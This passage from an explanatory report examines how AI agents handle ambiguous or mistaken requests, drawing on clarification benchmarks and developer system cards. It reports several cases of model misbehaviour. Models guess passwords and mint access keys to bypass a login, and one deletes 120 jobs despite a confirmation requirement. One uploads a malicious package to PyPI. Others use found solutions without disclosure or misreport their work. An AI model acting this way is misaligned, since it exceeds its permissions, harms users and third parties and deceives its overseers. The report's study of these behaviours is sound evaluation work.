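In nine other runs, neither the request nor the repository resolved the ambiguity. The agent had a tool for asking questions and an instruction to use it when an ambiguity prevented a sound choice. It asked and stopped in five runs. In the other four, it changed the code without asking, twice for returns only and twice in the shared function. All four versions passed every test, including a clean set that the agent couldn't alter.

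The tests could check only that existing features still worked, because a test of expedited warehouse orders would have had to assume an answer to the question the user left open. Two incompatible designs therefore passed every test. A researcher has to record whether an agent asked, as well as whether the tests passed, to know whether it had grounds for its choice.

This experiment concerns a missing decision, not a wrong name, and it is too small to compare agents. The agent asked in one of three runs in each of two setups and in all three runs in the third, but the setups differed in both model and harness. When the agent asked, the feature remained unfinished until someone answered.

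### The case against frequent questions

A question interrupts the user, who may be away for hours or may resent being asked something the agent could have looked up. Whether asking more questions is worthwhile depends on how often requests are unclear and how serious mistakes are.

Claude Sonnet 3.5's results from Ambig-SWE illustrate this. Suppose that 10 of every 100 requests are unclear, a question takes 2 minutes of the user's time, and every missed question leads to a mistake. If a mistake wastes 30 minutes, the user loses about 247 minutes with the mild instruction and about 113 with the strong one, so encouraging questions saves time. If a mistake wastes only 5 minutes, the totals are 44 and 88, and the mild instruction is better.

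*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) penalises both missed and needless questions. Each of its 300 software and database tasks leaves out three to five details that the agent can't find by searching or guessing. On the software tasks, four models' questions covered 24% to 36% of the missing details, and 26% to 57% of their questions were relevant. The models solved 67% to 85% of these tasks when they had all the information, but only 1% to 9% when they had to ask for it. That drop exaggerates how bad they were at asking, because failing to get one detail was enough to fail the task. An agent with a 35% chance of getting each of four details would get all four 1.5% of the time.

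About a fifth of these gaps are contradictions. In one that resembles a wrong name, the request is for statistics on schools in northern California but names schools in southern California. An agent can often detect such a conflict from the request alone. Without access to the databases, Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of all gaps instead of 61%, but the decline was smallest for contradictions. With `load_settings`, the conflict is between the request and the repository, so the agent has to look in the repository to detect it.

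Looking first can also prevent needless questions. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark in which agents clarify software requirements with a client, instructs the agent to inspect the existing code before asking, but to treat what the code does now as evidence of what the client wants, not proof. The harness may also affect how readily a model asks. When Fang and colleagues ran the same Qwen model on 80 complete problems from ClarifyCodeBench, it asked a needless question on 5% of them in Claude Code and 32.5% in OpenHands.

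But an agent that searches for too long may ask too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents missing information at set points during long tasks. On one set of tasks, agents that learned the missing goal a tenth of the way through had a 78% chance of succeeding in at least one of three attempts, compared with 40% for agents that never learned it. By 70% of the way through, learning the goal no longer helped. Details about input data remained useful until about halfway. A wrong function name is probably more like a missing goal than a missing detail about input data, because later edits depend on it.

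When the agents could decide for themselves whether to ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a session, and Claude 50%. Gulati and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much. But every request in these sessions lacked some information, so 52% isn't obviously excessive, although an agent could complete some of the tasks without asking.

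None of these experiments measured how much a question disrupts a real person. Simulated users reply at once and don't lose their train of thought. Older research on interruptions, which Gulati and colleagues cite, found that the disruption depends on when the interruption comes. A single figure for that disruption, such as 2 minutes, is therefore a rough guess.

If the user can easily correct a mistake, it may be better for an agent to act before asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a method that estimates whether a question or a later correction would be more useful. When simulated users could correct wrong answers, the method asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications, including corrections, than the other methods tested. In a household planning task without such corrections, it satisfied up to 59% of users' preferences, about 6 percentage points more than an agent that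 always asked.

An agent can also act and then report the choices it made. Fang and colleagues built a plugin for Claude Code that lists decisions the request left open, and tested it on 40 small changes to real projects. With the plugin, 46% of the decisions in the agent's final reports came with an explanation of what the user had left open, what the agent chose and what the alternative was. Without it, 3% did. The user can read such a report when convenient and ignore the choices that don't matter, but the report comes too late if the agent has already deleted the wrong function and there is no backup.

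## What developers report about released models

Most academic experiments on mistaken requests used models that developers have since replaced. Developers test their newest models before release and publish some of the results in system cards, reports on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's cards are especially long. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for that model stingy by comparison.

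Two of Anthropic's tests are relevant to mistaken requests, although the requests may contain no spelling errors. The false-premises test checks whether a model corrects a wrong assumption in a question. The input-hallucination test checks whether a model invents the content of a missing attachment or the output of a tool it doesn't have.

### False premises

In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a test based on made-up concepts, theories and research. Anthropic asks the model directly whether each one exists, and also asks an indirect question that assumes it does, such as how people usually apply it. If the model rejects the premise when asked directly but goes along with it when asked indirectly, Anthropic counts this as dishonest, because the model seems to be telling users what they want to hear.

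For a fictional package, the two questions might be "Does `express-fastrouter` exist?" and "How do I add a route with `express-fastrouter`?" The direct question is a knowledge check, like the one Hagendorff and colleagues used.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card's results, gives honesty rates of 80.0% for Mythos Preview, 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The card's own caption labels the measure "dishonesty rate", which must be an error, since Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as the most consistent model.

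The honesty rate may differ from the share of false premises that a model corrects. By Anthropic's definition, a model that believes a fictional concept is real and accepts it in both questions is wrong but not dishonest. Suppose two models each get 100 false premises. The first recognises 60 and corrects all of them when asked indirectly, so it is never dishonest, but it misleads the user about the other 40. The second recognises 95 but answers as if 10 of those were true, so it is dishonest 10 times and misleads the user 15 times in all. Unless Anthropic scores the unrecognised premises separately, the first model gets the better honesty score although the second is more useful.

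The scores also can't be compared with earlier ones, because Anthropic changed the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, published in February, included a false-premises test. By April that version was too easy to show differences between models, so Anthropic made it substantially harder. The 76.0% is Opus 4.6's score on the harder version.

Even on that version, the best model fabricated more when a request treated a fictional package as established, which fits the pattern Dasu and colleagues found.

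### Missing files and missing tools

For the input-hallucination test, Anthropic used two sets of 500 prompts. In the first, the user asks the model to run code, read a file, run a command or query a database, but the model has no tool to do so. It should decline and say it lacks the tool. In the second, the prompt is incomplete. It may contain a template with an unfilled blank, mention an attachment that isn't there, or refer to an earlier conversation that never happened. The model should point out what is missing and ask for it.

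These cases are easier than a request about `load_profile`. The model has the whole prompt in its context, so it can tell without searching that there is no attachment, whereas a function it can't find might be in a file it hasn't opened.

Anthropic found that earlier models often made up a tool call and its result, as though a database or command line had responded. A user who asked how many tests were failing could get an invented number that looked like the output of a real test run. Mythos Preview consistently replied that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command the user could run. It had the lowest hallucination rate on both sets of prompts.

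The comparison exaggerates its lead over Opus 4.6 because Anthropic deliberately selected prompts on which Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate. Cancer-Myth puts its older models at a similar disadvantage. The description also mentions no matching set of complete prompts, which would show whether a model sometimes reports an attached file as missing.

### From fixed prompts to an automated audit

Later cards instead measure input hallucination with an automated audit. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) each report it as one of several dozen scores from the audit.

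1. An investigator model receives a short description of a scenario, usually written by a person.
2. It sets up the scenario and plays the user. It can give the tested model instructions and tools, simulate the tools' results, and go back to try a different approach.
3. A judge model reads the record and scores the tested model's behaviour. For input hallucination, a lower score is better and the worst is 10.
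4. Anthropic averages the scores over all the sessions.

The definition also covers inventing or seriously misrepresenting the contents of files, the output of tools, or what the user said earlier. A model that misreads an existing file and one that invents a missing file can both get a bad score, so the average doesn't show how often either happens.

The average also depends on the choice of scenarios. The judge scores nearly every session for hallucination, even if the scenario was designed to test something else. Suppose one scenario in ten gives the model a chance to invent an input, and the average score in those scenarios falls from 4 to 2. If every other scenario scores zero, the overall average falls only from 0.4 to 0.2. Anthropic warns that such scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

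The available results suggest improvement, but they come from two kinds of test and don't form a single series. In June, between the two, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did markedly better on hallucination than Sonnet 4.6.

| Model | Card | Test of input hallucination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Two sets of 500 prompts | Lowest rate of the models tested |
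| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Audit with about 3,200 sessions | Slightly worse average than recent models, within the expected noise |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Audit with about 4,100 sessions | Significantly better than earlier models |

The September results come from Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anyone can use Fable, but Anthropic gives only vetted users direct access to Mythos.

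The honesty sections of the July and September cards don't include the false-premises test, so these cards have no figure to compare with Mythos Preview's 80.0%. Both include AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge scored by adding a point for each correct answer and subtracting one for each wrong answer, with no change for declining to answer. Opus 5 gave more correct answers than Opus 4.8 but also more wrong ones. Mythos 5.1 declined questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct answers and more wrong ones.

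Mythos 5.1's net score was 0.57. A model could get that score by answering 70% of the questions correctly and 13% incorrectly and declining the rest, or by answering every question and getting 21.5% wrong. The second model would be a worse choice for someone asking about an obscure package, although the test doesn't measure how either would respond to a question about a package that doesn't exist.

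Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, replacing Fable 5.1 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes the model as more willing to question conclusions it has inherited and better at finding the root causes of bugs. That could help when a bug report contains a wrong diagnosis, but the page gives no figures for it. Its benchmark table covers abilities such as coding and scientific research, but not honesty.

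### Inventing what the task lacks

A model can also respond to a missing item by trying to obtain or create it. Anthropic found an example while training Mythos 5.1. In a small share of training tasks, the model had to use a computer that opened on a login screen, but the prompt gave no username or password. Training rewarded attempts that got past the screen, so the model learned to guess common combinations such as "admin" and "admin123". In more extreme cases, it created new access keys to bypass the login.

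Anthropic then tested whether the behaviour carried over to tasks that had not rewarded it. Every Claude model it tested guessed login details in every run, and Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious workarounds in about 20% of runs. In ordinary use, a model should tell the user that it needs a password.

This result is compatible with Mythos 5.1's improved score for input hallucination because the two measure different things. A model can report accurately that it has no password and still try to guess one. The training problem may also explain why some agents carry on when a file is missing. If training tasks reward only completed work, a model that stops and reports the missing file presumably receives no reward. Nobody has shown that this explains the results of Mohammadi and colleagues, in which GPT-5 never reported the missing values.

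Anthropic found that about half of its training environments for computer use rewarded such workarounds or made them possible. It removed those environments until it could improve them and added others that discourage the behaviour. These changes apply to future training and did not affect Fable 5.1.

A model can also act without the permission it needs. In one example from the Opus 5 card, a user asked the model to "clean up the batch". A later system message required explicit confirmation in the current turn for deleting data. The model noted this requirement in its private reasoning, decided that the earlier request was enough, and deleted all 120 jobs in the batch without asking.

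The instruction required the model to ask a question, so it didn't need to judge whether one was worthwhile. Written rules evidently don't guarantee that a model will stop. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8, although reckless tool use was significantly less common. Mythos 5.1 was significantly less likely to ignore such constraints than earlier models.

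What a model creates can also affect people outside the project. Anthropic reports that in a 2026 incident, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI. Slopsquatting normally needs a human attacker to publish the package, but an agent with access to a registry could publish it itself. Anthropic has since begun to examine this risk. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the newest card, with sections on the model's tendency to publish harmful content to public package registries and on impossible tasks.

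### What models tell the user

Anthropic's results on disclosure vary with what the model has found. In one test, Opus 5 had to analyse a dataset using existing code. Either the data had a planted flaw, such as missing values, or the code handled the data badly, for instance by recording broken measurements as zero. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 identified the problem in every case, as did Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. The flaws were obvious and were in files the model had to read.

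Another test used coding tasks whose solution was already somewhere in the working environment, for example in a newer release of the package. Mythos 5.1 used such a solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. A model that silently repairs a wrong name could likewise do the task correctly without telling the user how. But disclosing the source of an answer is different from correcting a user's mistake, so the 70.1% can't be used to estimate how often models repair names silently.

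Anthropic also used an automated classifier to look for training episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of tasks, the classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. It would catch a model that changed the task and claimed to have done the original, but not one that simply didn't mention the change. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates of false reports are probably higher.

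Some models appear to recognise internally that they have invented something. Anthropic examined this in Mythos 5.1 with a program that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary English. In some transcripts, the model made something up and, according to the description, treated it as fabricated. In others, it left out a warning that it seemed to consider important, or acted as though the user had approved something they hadn't. These transcripts came mostly from an early version of the model, and Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged them as concerning. They are evidence that such cases occur, but not of how common they are.

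The MASK test measures whether a model will contradict its own stated belief under pressure from the user or from instructions. Mythos 5.1 did worse on it than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When instructed to assert a conspiracy theory, such as that the moon landing was faked, it sometimes recognised in its written reasoning that the claim was false but went along because it judged the request to be low-harm. A model may also go along with a user's mistake if it looks harmless, although a wrong function name and a false belief about the moon landing call for different responses.

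### Tests chosen by the developer

Anthropic's tests cover newer models than most academic studies do, and some of the audit's sessions continue real work done by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic chooses what to test, when to replace a test and which results to publish. The false-premises and input-hallucination prompts are private, so outsiders can't check whether they are fair or rerun them on a competitor's model. Keeping the prompts private does make developers less likely to train a model on them by accident.

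The judge in the Fable 5.1 audit was Mythos 5, another Claude model. Judges can favour models from their own developer, but this matters less when every model in the comparison is a Claude model. In a separate test, Mythos 5.1 scored a transcript only about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude had written it. A larger concern is that the judge may miss a false premise. If it treats a fictional package as real, it may not mark the answer as a hallucination.

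Outside testing of Opus 5 doesn't cover how it handles mistakes in prompts either. Before the model's release, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether it would sabotage or refuse safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that its simulated scenarios differ from real use and that the audit has limited coverage of very long sessions and impossible tasks.

None of these tests measures how a model handles ordinary typos or a prompt that gets a function's name wrong. Anthropic's investigator model can already work with copies of the company's internal codebases, so a future audit could include the misnamed-function test outlined earlier.
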